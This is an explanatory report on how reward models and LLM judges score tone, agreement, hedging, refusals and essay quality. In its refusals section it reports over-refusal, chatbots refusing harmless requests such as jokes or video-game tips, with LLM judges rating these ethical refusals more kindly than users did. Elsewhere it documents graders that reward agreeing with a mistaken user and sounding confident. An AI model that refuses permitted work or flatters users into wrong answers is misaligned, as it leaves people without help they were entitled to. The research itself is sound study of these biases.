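A large gap also remained between published Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much data ordinary training would need to close the gap.

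The base model also matters in newer reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. *RewardBench 2* reports a score of 81.2 on these questions for the Llama-based version of Skywork's second-generation reward model and 72.9 for the Qwen-based version of the same size. Because the score combines accuracy with even-handedness, the difference may reflect accuracy as well as arbitrary preferences.

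### From single words to full answers

The main limitation of this work is that one-word replies to questions about value may not predict how a reward model scores full answers. Developers train reward models mostly on answers of a sentence or more, so a single word is an unusual input, and a fragment of code even more so. The models also tolerated bad grammar in these tests, with one ranking "miraculous" above "miracle" as the greatest thing ever.

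A word's valence is also a poor proxy for an answer's tone. A reward model could score "love" above "murder" when the prompt asks for the greatest thing, yet give the same score to a cheerful and a sombre explanation of the same facts.

Christian and colleagues found some similar patterns in the longer replies from their optimisation search, including low scores for code and high scores for answers that call the question subjective. But many of these replies were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write, and the researchers didn't formally test the framing effect on them.

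Research on politeness gives a further reason for caution. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models chose what a speaker would tell someone who had, for example, baked a bad cake. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two sets of preference data and estimated how much weight each gave to being informative and to being kind. The base model's influence persisted throughout training, as it did in the work on reward models. But Qwen generally gave more weight to being informative and less to being kind than Llama did, although the Qwen-based reward model had favoured words such as "love" and "friends". These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different sizes of model and one tested language models while the other tested reward models. But they suggest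 that a model's preference for warm words doesn't reliably indicate a preference for warm replies.

Some evidence also links rewards to model families in longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewards that five reward models gave 4,800 answers with how typical each answer was of particular language models' writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards, although they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

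## How reward models score whole answers in different tones

A reward model's tendency to score the word "love" highly matters for training mainly if it extends to the tone of full answers. In tests on full answers, some reward models score a positive tone slightly higher, while others show no consistent preference.

### Sentiment in an early open reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and a set of human choices used to train it. The set, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 160,800 pairs of conversations that differ mainly in the chatbot's last reply. In each pair, a person chose the more helpful or less harmful reply.

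GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 yes-or-no features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that the data should teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were features that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted this formula to the rewards:

reward = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the conversation has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α is the same for both conversations in a pair, so the fit compares replies to the same prompt. Each β, which the study calls a feature imprint, is the difference in reward associated with one feature when the other features are the same.

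Positive sentiment was among the five features that raised rewards most, along with harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and respect for privacy. Harmlessness had an imprint of 2.09, so under the Bradley–Terry formula a harmless reply would have an 89% chance of beating a harmful one that matched it on everything else.

Revel and colleagues use the term "alignment resistance" for the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the reply that people rejected. That share was 26%, compared with 43% for an earlier version of the model that hadn't trained on these choices. Training corrected many of the earlier disagreements but introduced new ones in 8% of all pairs.

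Much of the 26% may come from noisy data, although the term implies that the model fails to learn. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither reply in 73% of pairs. Among the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. The reward model also matched human choices about as often as OpenAI's contractors matched one another. The 26% includes every kind of disagreement, so it doesn't measure bias towards a tone.

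The evidence about tone comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers had a small language model, Mistral 7B, change the style of the replies in a random 1% of the pairs (about 1,600) while keeping their meaning. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the new versions, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness hadn't changed. The reward model disagreed with the human choice 29% of the time after the style change, compared with 26% before.

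To find out which changes in style were responsible, the researchers related each switch from agreement to disagreement to the labels that the rewriting had changed. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the chosen reply became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected reply became more positive. (The text of the study describes both figures as effects on the chosen reply, but the symbol for the second refers to the rejected one.)

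Both effects are small, and both are what we would expect from a reward model that favours a positive tone. If 10% of pairs switched when the sentiment stayed the same, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise that to 11.2%. *SEAL* summarises the result as a danger of making text more positive, but the danger depends on which reply changes. Making both replies equally cheerful would presumably leave most rankings unchanged.

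The reward model is also old and small, with 435 million parameters compared with 8 billion in many later open reward models. It is built on DeBERTa, a type of language model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

### Reward models and LLM judges on the same pairs

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, gives reward models and LLM judges the same answers. For each type of bias, the researchers drew 500 pairs of answers from a collection in which people had chosen one answer from each pair. They excluded pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed any emotional tone from the chosen answer and added one to the rejected answer, changing as little else as possible.

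The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the rewritten answers, and kept a pair only if the model still preferred the answer that people had chosen. This left 397 pairs for tone. Two PhD students checked 12 of them and found that in all 12, the rewriting had added the tone and the better answer was still better. With only 12 pairs checked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 25%.

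The measure is

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right before the rewrite and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before it

where "right" means that the grader preferred the answer people had chosen. The table gives the results for tone, with the seven LLM judges that received no special training for grading on the left and the seven reward models on the right. Accuracy is the percentage of right verdicts on the original pairs.

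| LLM judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Reward model | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 84 | 3.0 | Skywork V2 (Llama) | 80 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83 | 5.5 | Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 81 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 6.7 | RewardBench 2 (Llama Instruct) | 79 | 8.6 |
| o4-mini | 82 | 8.3 | RewardBench 2 (Llama Base) | 76 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69 | 10.6 | RewardBench 2 (Tulu) | 73 | 12.4 |
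| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 12.3 | GRM (Llama) | 77 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 | 22.3 | Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | 76 | 14.9 |

The median is 8.3% for the judges and 9.3% for the reward models, so the two kinds of grader are about equally sensitive. Small differences between individual models mean little, since the best reward model's 4.7% is about 15 verdicts and Claude's 5.5% is about 18.

Four more judges, trained specifically for grading, were much more sensitive, at 21% to 51%. Some of that sensitivity is probably random inconsistency, since a judge that chose at random would have a sensitivity of 50% without any bias. One of the four, JudgeLM, was right on only half of the original pairs.

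Tone is one of the weaker cues for reward models in the benchmark. Their median sensitivity was 38% to attractive formatting and 22% to length.

The test measures only whether an emotional tone can make a grader prefer the worse answer, and the example that Zhou and colleagues print is cheerful. High sensitivity is therefore evidence that a grader likes an emotional tone, but low sensitivity doesn't show that it ignores tone. As in CALM, only the worse answer is emotional, so a grader that dislikes emotion also keeps its verdicts. JudgeBiasBench doesn't show whether a reward model would mark down a correct but angry answer.

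The benchmark's rates could be too low because its filter removed any pair in which a cheerful tone misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of those pairs may have been among the most likely to mislead other graders. The rates could also overstate the loss of accuracy because they don't count wrong verdicts that become right. Across the nine types of bias that apply to reward models, the Llama-based Skywork V2 changed 288 right verdicts to wrong ones and 243 wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, though its overall sensitivity was 11%. The published results don't include the counts for tone alone.

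### Searching without a list of suspects

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues had language models propose the features to test, because a test for one chosen trait, such as cheerfulness, can't reveal a preference for another. They examined the Llama-based Skywork V2 model on 20 topics, including Python debugging, medical advice and emotional support for relationship problems.

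For each topic, several small chatbots answered a set of questions and the reward model scored the answers. A language model read the scored answers and suggested features that might explain the high rewards. Other models rewrote answers with and without each feature, and the reward model and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded both versions. The program kept the features that the reward model rated highest and the judge rated lowest, prompted for variations on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. In total, it tried about 320 features per topic.

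The search can find preferences that few people would think to test. On political questions, it started from the idea that answers with typing errors score higher, which was false. A variation, extra spaces between words, did raise the reward, and the search ended with "triple spaces between words".

It produced 17 candidate biases on seven topics, and ten held up on new questions. None of the 17 was a general tone such as cheerful, sad or angry. The closest was ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" Two others resemble emotional support, and both concerned answers to users who wanted confirmation of a conspiracy theory. One was praising the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism, and the other was suggesting the user talk to a mental health professional if the topic was distressing. The questions about relationship problems, where a bias towards warmth might seem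 most likely, produced no candidates.

This is only weak evidence that the reward model has no tonal bias. By default, the rewriting models had instructions to keep each answer's style and tone, so they would have struggled to make an answer more cheerful. The search also rarely proposes features that are missing from the sampled answers, and chatbots seldom write angry answers. Separately, the researchers added an artificial bonus for openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly". The model that suggests features could still identify these openings when random noise was much larger than the bonus, so a strong preference for a common, friendly opening would have been fairly easy to find.

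In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) instead measured many features at once in ordinary answers. They used two collections of human choices. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs of answers, drawn from 21 chatbots. The other, which they call COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs, and all its answers to a given prompt come from the same chatbot.

The researchers trained 25 small reward models on overlapping parts of each collection, leaving each pair of answers out of the training data for five of the models. They averaged the probabilities that those five gave to the answer humans chose. They then trained a small neural network to predict this average from the differences between the two answers on 84 features, including 28 emotions and 23 dialogue acts, such as thanking or apologising. They used a standard method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed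 to each prediction.

A positive number in the next table means that the reward models did better when the answer people chose had more of the feature, as would happen if the models favoured that feature, and a negative number means that they did worse. Only the signs and relative sizes of the numbers matter.

| Feature | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Thanking | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Apology | −0.07 | 0.00 |
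| Complaint | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Appreciation | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Approval | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Disapproval | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Neutral emotion | +0.05 | −0.04 |

Thanking, apology and complaint either count against an answer or make little difference in both PRISM and COMMUNITY. Appreciation, which probably includes openings such as "Great question!", counts against an answer in both. But anger counts against an answer in PRISM and slightly in its favour in COMMUNITY, and approval, disapproval and neutral emotion also change sign between the two.

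The politeness results are closer to what a preference for a pleasant manner would produce. The reward models seemed to penalise impolite answers in PRISM and favour polite ones in COMMUNITY. In COMMUNITY they also appeared to favour answers that acknowledged the user's feelings, although the two answers differed on this in only about 0.2% of pairs.

The result for apologies may reflect refusals more than tone. The program that detected dialogue acts read only the first sentence of each answer, and a refusal often begins with "I'm sorry". Refusals were present in PRISM but almost absent from COMMUNITY, where the figure for apology is zero. The network had a separate feature for refusals, but such labels are imperfect, so some of the effect of refusals could still be attributed to apologies.

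Emotion had a modest influence overall. In PRISM, the 28 emotions together shifted the predictions less than half as much as the length and complexity of the answers did, though in COMMUNITY the two effects were nearly equal. The reward models also tended to do better when two answers differed strongly in emotion, a nonlinear effect that a single positive or negative number can't describe.

Some of the sign changes may be noise, since the 28 emotions overlap and the figures have no margins of error. The reward models, which had 1 billion parameters, were also weak, ranking only 63% of unseen pairs correctly in PRISM and 69% in COMMUNITY. The researchers deliberately trained them for longer than was best for accuracy. Still, the effects of approval and anger on scores differed between the two datasets, even though the base model was the same and the training was nearly the same, which suggests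 that these preferences depend on the data.

### Small preferences during training

A preference affects the bias sensitivity rate only if it reverses a verdict. Suppose a reward model scores right answers 3 points above wrong ones and adds 0.02 for a cheerful tone. A cheerful wrong answer never beats a plain right one, so the rate is zero. If two answers are equally good, the cheerful one has a 50.5% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula, which hardly any test could distinguish from 50%.

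A chatbot in training can still learn from the 0.02. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

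Suppose a chatbot writes eight answers to 17 + 25. If four are right and score 3, and four are wrong and score 0, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Later in training, all eight answers are right, but four are plain and score 3.00, and four are cheerful and score 3.02. The mean is now 3.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the cheerful answers get +1 and the plain ones −1. The push towards cheerfulness is as strong as the earlier push towards the right sum, even though the difference in reward is 150 times smaller.

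Real answers also differ in other ways. If those differences gave the rewards a standard deviation of 0.5, the average advantage of a cheerful answer would be only about 0.02. That can still accumulate across prompts, because the bonus is in the same direction on every one.

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of score shifts too small to change a ranking. In all seven reward models, the rewrites reduced the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The reduction ranged from 7% for the Llama-based Skywork V2, whose accuracy barely fell, to 45% for two other models. These figures combine nine types of bias, including formatting and length, so the reduction for tone alone is probably smaller.

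Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot may never learn to exploit a reward model's bias if the favoured text is very different from what it normally writes. None of the sampled answers to Python questions ended with "Hope this helps!", so a bonus for that phrase would have no effect until the chatbot happened to produce it. But 33% of the sampled answers about conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance. If a reward model favours such praise, training could make it more common from the first round.

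A small bonus for cheerfulness may affect a chatbot more than a large penalty for anger, because chatbots often write cheerful answers and rarely write the angry ones that would be penalized. Tests that use extreme tones can therefore reveal a strong reaction that has little effect on training, yet miss a weak preference that affects it more.

### Do reward models and LLM judges lean in different directions?

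At face value, *SEAL* and the single-word tests suggest that reward models prefer a positive tone, while CALM and its 2026 repetition suggest that LLM judges prefer a neutral one.

But these findings come from very different material. Many of the conversations in *SEAL* involve harmful requests, where a positive reply may be more considerate in ways the helpfulness and harmlessness labels don't capture. CALM's questions are mostly arithmetic problems, where cheerful remarks add nothing and may obscure the steps. A grader with no general preference for any tone could therefore favour positive replies in *SEAL* and plain ones in CALM.

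JudgeBiasBench removes this difference in material, and the contrast largely disappears. The median sensitivities of the seven judges without special training and the seven reward models are one percentage point apart. Two of the graders can be compared more closely because both are based on Qwen3-8B. The ordinary chat model, acting as a judge, had a sensitivity of 10.6%, and the Skywork reward model had a sensitivity of 6.5%. We would expect the opposite order if reward models especially favored cheerful answers. However, the reward model was also much more accurate, at 81% against 69%, which may be why it changed fewer verdicts.

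Results for Skywork V2 are also evidence against a general preference for cheerful answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a broad mix of questions, the Llama-based version favoured only bold text out of seven formatting features. An earlier reward model in their comparison also favoured bold text but penalised exclamation marks and emojis, which are common signs of a cheerful tone.

CALM's rewrites affected typed decision models about as strongly as LLM judges, so giving a number instead of a written verdict doesn't seem to reduce the effect of tone. Reward models could still behave differently because they learn from a different kind of data.

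Differences in the material graded explain the apparent contrast at least as well as differences between the graders. The reward model in *SEAL* probably has a mild preference for positive tone, but there is little reason to assume that newer ones share it. The most useful missing test is to have reward models score CALM's better answers after an emotional rewrite. The rewrites are public, so nobody would need to write new answers. If a reward model marked down both the cheerful and the angry rewrites, that would be strong evidence against a general preference for positive tone.

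## Disagreement, doubt and refusal in a neutral tone

Suppose a user writes that 17 + 25 is 43. A chatbot could contradict the user ("The answer is 42"), express doubt ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's 42") or refuse ("I can't help with homework"). All three replies are calm, but the user may not welcome any of them. A grader that reacts to unwelcome content could give all three lower scores, and a test that rewrites answers in an emotional tone would not detect this bias.

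### Agreeing with the user

To test how graders react to agreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o used the double rewriting from *RATE* to produce two versions of each answer, one that validated the user's view and mirrored their wording, and one without such language. Graders and paid human raters compared the two versions.

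People chose the agreeable version about half the time, while three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The reward models' miscalibration rate of about 40% on these pairs means little, because the raters hardly agreed among themselves. Their average agreement was 74.1%, counting a unanimous vote of three as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. They were therefore unanimous on only about 22% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random votes. No grader could reliably predict majorities like these. The raters probably weren't careless, since raters recruited in the same way were unanimous on about 42% of the pairs that differed in list formatting. More probably, people have divided tastes about agreement in responses or don't much care about it. In either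 case, the judges' strong preference for agreement doesn't reflect a similar human preference.

These pairs compared an agreeable answer with a neutral one, so neither answer had to contradict the user. To test plain disagreement, Fein and colleagues took questions on maths, reasoning and general knowledge, added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and checked which answer each of five reward models scored highest. They kept only questions that the reward model had got right without the suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer can't explain a switch to the user's wrong one.

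| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong (%) | Sided with a user who was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| RewardBench 2 (Llama Instruct) | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama) | 30.8 | 89.3 |

Ideally the first column would be 0 and the second 100. In the second column, the user only confirms an answer that the reward model already ranked first, so the column also shows how often an added sentence changes the ranking. The old OpenAssistant model stopped ranking the right answer first in 40% of these cases, so some of its apparent agreement with wrong users is probably instability. The RewardBench 2 model almost never did, so the user's opinion must account for nearly all of its 58% agreement with wrong users.

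The problem was worst in school maths, where the RewardBench 2 model favoured answers that agreed with the mistaken user 76% of the time and the Llama-based Skywork model 51%. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, the rates were 27% and 12%. Fein's team did not ask people to rate these answers, but the models' preferences in these cases are wrong by the correctness standard.

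### Vague answers

A chatbot can also avoid unwelcome content by making few disputable claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions about research on language processing, a subject where a vague answer is clearly worse. Each answer had two versions of roughly the same length, one that touched briefly on many aspects of the subject and one that covered a single aspect in more depth.

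The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges also favoured vagueness more than people did. The next table compares the reward models with people on all five features in the study.

| Feature | Reward models that preferred it (%) | People who preferred it (%) | Conflict with the human majority (%) |
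|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5 | about the same | 12.6 |
| Greater length | 60.1 | 33.7 | under 50 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | over 50 |
| Vagueness | about 61 | much lower | over 50 |
| Agreement | slightly below people | about 50 | 40.6 |

The average conflict was 39.4%. The researchers also calculated each feature's correlation with choices, from −1 (the version with more of the feature always loses) to +1 (it always wins). Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly avoided them, and +0.36 for a reward model, which moderately favoured them. Agreement probably contributed little to the gap, since the reward models preferred it no more often than people did.

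The result for vagueness has two weaknesses. The three raters also wrote the study, so they knew the purpose of the test, though they understood the technical questions. The vague answers may also have looked better organised. In the published example, the vague answer has a series of labelled headings, while the specific one is continuous prose. These reward models strongly favour lists, so they might have chosen the vague answer for its layout.

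### Stated doubt

Hedging differs from vagueness because a hedged answer can still be specific. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42" gives the same answer as "The answer is 42", so a grader that penalises the hedged version can't be doing so for missing content.

Fein and colleagues compared hedged and direct versions of right and wrong answers. They argue that a sound reward model which is capable of the task should follow this order:

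direct right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong

A small penalty for hedging a right answer is acceptable. The penalty is a fault if it makes a judge score a hedged right answer below a direct wrong one, or a hesitant mistake below a confident one.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer beat direct wrong answer (%, range over four question sets) |
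|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 | 27–39 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 30.6 | 2–10 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 23.1 | 3–24 |
| RewardBench 2 (Llama Instruct) | 22.6 | 6–63 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama) | 27.1 | 1–10 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. In school maths, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. All five models also usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to one with a hedge, except on PlausibleQA, where the RewardBench 2 model chose the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

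The Llama-based Skywork model preferred direct answers to hedged ones almost as strongly when it had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, although a reward model might reasonably penalize hedging only when it can identify the right answer. It chose the direct version of the right answer 93% to 100% of the time when its ranking was correct, depending on the question set, and 87% to 100% of the time when its ranking was wrong.

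In a related test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. If a model favoured high confidence only where it could identify the right answer, its preference for high confidence would correlate strongly with its accuracy. The correlations ranged from roughly zero for OpenAssistant to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model. A chatbot trained on such rewards would learn to sound confident largely regardless of whether it was right.

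LLM judges also penalise doubt, although the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark built from 40 phrases that language models often use, half expressing certainty and half doubt. GPT-4o inserted the phrases into answers, and human annotators checked that the results sounded natural.

In one part of the benchmark, a judge marks an answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. In the other, it chooses the correct answer from a pair. The first two columns of figures below cover the correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

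| LLM judge | Right answers accepted, plain (%) | Right answers accepted, hedged (%) | Pairs judged correctly, both plain (%) | Right answer sounds certain (%) | Right answer hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
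| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 |

GPT-4o's 19-point drop on hedged answers is hard to defend, because the judge had the reference answer to check them against. But GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged, so the penalty isn't universal even among judges of that period.

Phrases expressing certainty, such as "I am confident that", also lowered every judge's accuracy on pairs when they appeared in the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 2.4 points with phrases of certainty and 5.0 with phrases of doubt, so perhaps half of its apparent penalty for doubt is a preference for answers without either kind of phrase. The larger Llama model's accuracy fell 5.2 and 16.5 points, so doubt itself would account for more of the drop. Some of the hedges are also unusually strong. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge could mistake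 the rest of that sentence for part of a refusal.

In a small study within *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, nine people judged 100 of the questions with reference answers, three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy over the full set fell by about 10 points when the answers were hedged. The human sample is too small to rule out a penalty of a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up. The annotators were checking facts, however, and people choosing between chatbots for their own use may well prefer the one that sounds sure.

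The penalty for expressing doubt can reverse a ranking. With the larger Llama model as judge, a stronger GPT model won 58.6% of comparisons with a weaker one. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8%.

### Refusals

A grader may penalise a refusal simply for being unhelpful, since it gives no answer, so the useful comparison is with how people react to the same refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, made this comparison by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on.

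A trained classifier, about 88% accurate in a test, sorted the answers by type. An ethical refusal cites harm, law or propriety, while a technical refusal cites a limitation such as having no access to current prices. A disclaimer is an answer that mentions one of these concerns but still attempts at least part of the task.

Ethical refusals won only 8% of users' votes, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 27% of Llama's. Part of this gap comes from ties, which users declared in 41% of these contests, GPT-4o in 19% and Llama in 15%. If a tie counts as half a win, the gap is much smaller, with refusals scoring 28.5% among users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama.

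Pasch also estimated the effect of each type of answer after adjusting for its length, its similarity to the request and the same features of the opposing answer. The table combines the estimates for wins and losses into the change in win share, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary answer.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | −8 | −7 | −12 |
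| Technical disclaimer | −9 | −6 | −12 |
| Ethical refusal | −30 | −9 | −20 |
| Technical refusal | −18 | −19 | −27 |

Users penalised ethical refusals much more than technical ones, and both judges did the reverse. GPT-4o treated technical refusals almost exactly as users did, and Llama penalised them more than users did, so the judges don't favour refusals in general.

Comparing disclaimers with refusals helps separate the penalty for expressing reservations from the penalty for an incomplete answer. Users penalized ethical disclaimers by 8 points and ethical refusals by 30, so most of the penalty for refusing seems to come from withholding the answer. GPT-4o penalized ethical refusals only 2 points more than ethical disclaimers, but technical refusals 13 points more than technical disclaimers. It therefore did penalize withholding an answer, but apparently much less when the reason was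 ethical. The separation is only approximate because some disclaimers come with partial answers.

Other evidence also suggests that people mind the missing help more than the word "no". In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study with 480 participants, partial compliance (giving general information without actionable details) reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

In an earlier analysis of the same Arena votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found that an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the win rate of ethical refusals by 9 points, perhaps because longer refusals contain reasons or alternatives. Length made no significant difference to technical refusals, where there may be less to explain.

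Many of the refusals that users disliked were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 30% of the requests that led to ethical refusals. Many of the others were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7% of votes and lost 55%, whereas refusals of requests flagged for illegal activity won 15% and lost 34%. Nobody has published the judges' verdicts split this way, so it is unclear whether they rate all ethical refusals more favourably or mainly the unnecessary ones.

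Pasch suggests that developers' safety training leads judges to treat an ethical refusal as good behaviour. That is plausible, but the Arena voters had written the requests themselves, and people who have just been refused may rate the refusal more harshly than an onlooker would. Ratings from people who hadn't made the request would show how much this contributes to the gap between voters and judges.

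Both judges are from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed. Refusals on ethical grounds remain common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses and found that most of the chatbots it examined justified their refusals this way.

### One aversion or several?

These penalties could all have a single cause. If people tend to choose answers that please them, preference data would teach a grader to mark down answers that contradict users, admit doubt or refuse requests. A single learned penalty for unwelcome content would be a simpler explanation than three separate biases. If it is correct, the most unwelcome answers should be penalised most, and a grader that strongly penalises one of the three kinds should also penalise the others.

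The results on refusals contradict the first prediction. Users liked ethical refusals least, yet both judges penalised them less than technical refusals. GPT-4o is the most informative case because researchers compared it with people in all three areas. It was one of the judges that favoured agreement more than people did. It also rejected hedged answers that people accepted, but it judged ethical refusals far less harshly than people did.

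Safety training may give ethical refusals a bonus that hides a single aversion. Technical refusals should get no such bonus, so they are a fairer test of the theory. Users penalised them by 18 points and Llama by 27, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o penalised them by 19 points, close to the users' figure, so it showed no sign of an extra aversion.

The results for the reward models don't support the second prediction either. OpenAssistant sided with mistaken users most often but had the smallest penalty for doubt, though it was close to guessing on the maths questions and so may have had little accuracy to lose. Among the other four, the RewardBench 2 model sided with mistaken users most often and penalised doubt least. Five models, three of them from the same developer, can't establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that models with more of one bias have more of the other. Fein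 and colleagues also found that a simple correction greatly reduced the penalty for doubt but did not work reliably for agreement. If both biases had the same source, the correction might have worked for both.

Another possible explanation is that graders favour answers that look complete and confident. This would explain their preference for confident mistakes and for vague answers that seem to cover everything. It doesn't explain why the phrase "I am confident that" made judges less likely to choose a right answer, or why GPT-4o penalised an ethical refusal only slightly more than an answer with an ethical disclaimer.

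The results therefore fit several separately learned preferences better than a single aversion to disagreement, doubt and refusal. A developer who has measured how a grader rates hedged answers still can't predict how it will rate refusals, or even whether it will rate them lower or higher than people do.

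## Harsh and lenient grading

Severity is how far a grader's scores fall below human scores for the same work (harsh) or above them (lenient). A grader can be harsh even if it treats polite, blunt and hedged answers alike. A general negativity bias in scoring would make LLM judges harsh on most kinds of work. They are harsh on student essays, but most accept wrong feedback on computer programs, and one judge's average scores for counselling sessions almost matched people's.

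### Why correlation can't reveal severity

Researchers often assess a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores. Suppose three judges score five essays out of 1,000. Judge B gives each essay 100 points less than judge A does, and judge C gives each essay 300 points plus half of A's score.

| Essay | Human | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 440 | 340 | 520 |
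| 2 | 500 | 480 | 380 | 540 |
| 3 | 600 | 640 | 540 | 620 |
| 4 | 700 | 660 | 560 | 630 |
| 5 | 800 | 780 | 680 | 690 |
| Mean | 600 | 600 | 500 | 600 |

All three judges have a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores. The formula shows why, with h for a human score and j for a judge's score:

r = Σ(h − mean h)(j − mean j) / √(Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(j − mean j)²)

The fraction uses only each score's distance from the same grader's mean. Taking 100 points off every essay also lowers the mean by 100, so the distances stay the same. Halving every distance, as judge C does, halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so its value doesn't change.

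With a pass mark of 600, three essays pass under the human scores but only one passes under judge B. Judge C is neither harsh nor lenient on average and passes the same three essays as the human scores, but it scores no essay above 750, so a prize with that cutoff would have no winner.

### Twelve judges and 977 essays

In an audit dated August 2026, Sunkavalli measured the severity of twelve LLM judges. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, setting the hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data. Each judge scored 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which grades essays on five competencies worth up to 200 points each, for a maximum of 1,000.

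Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition. In the table, a negative number means the judge was harsher than people.

| Judge | ENEM severity (points) | ENEM correlation | ASAP severity (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
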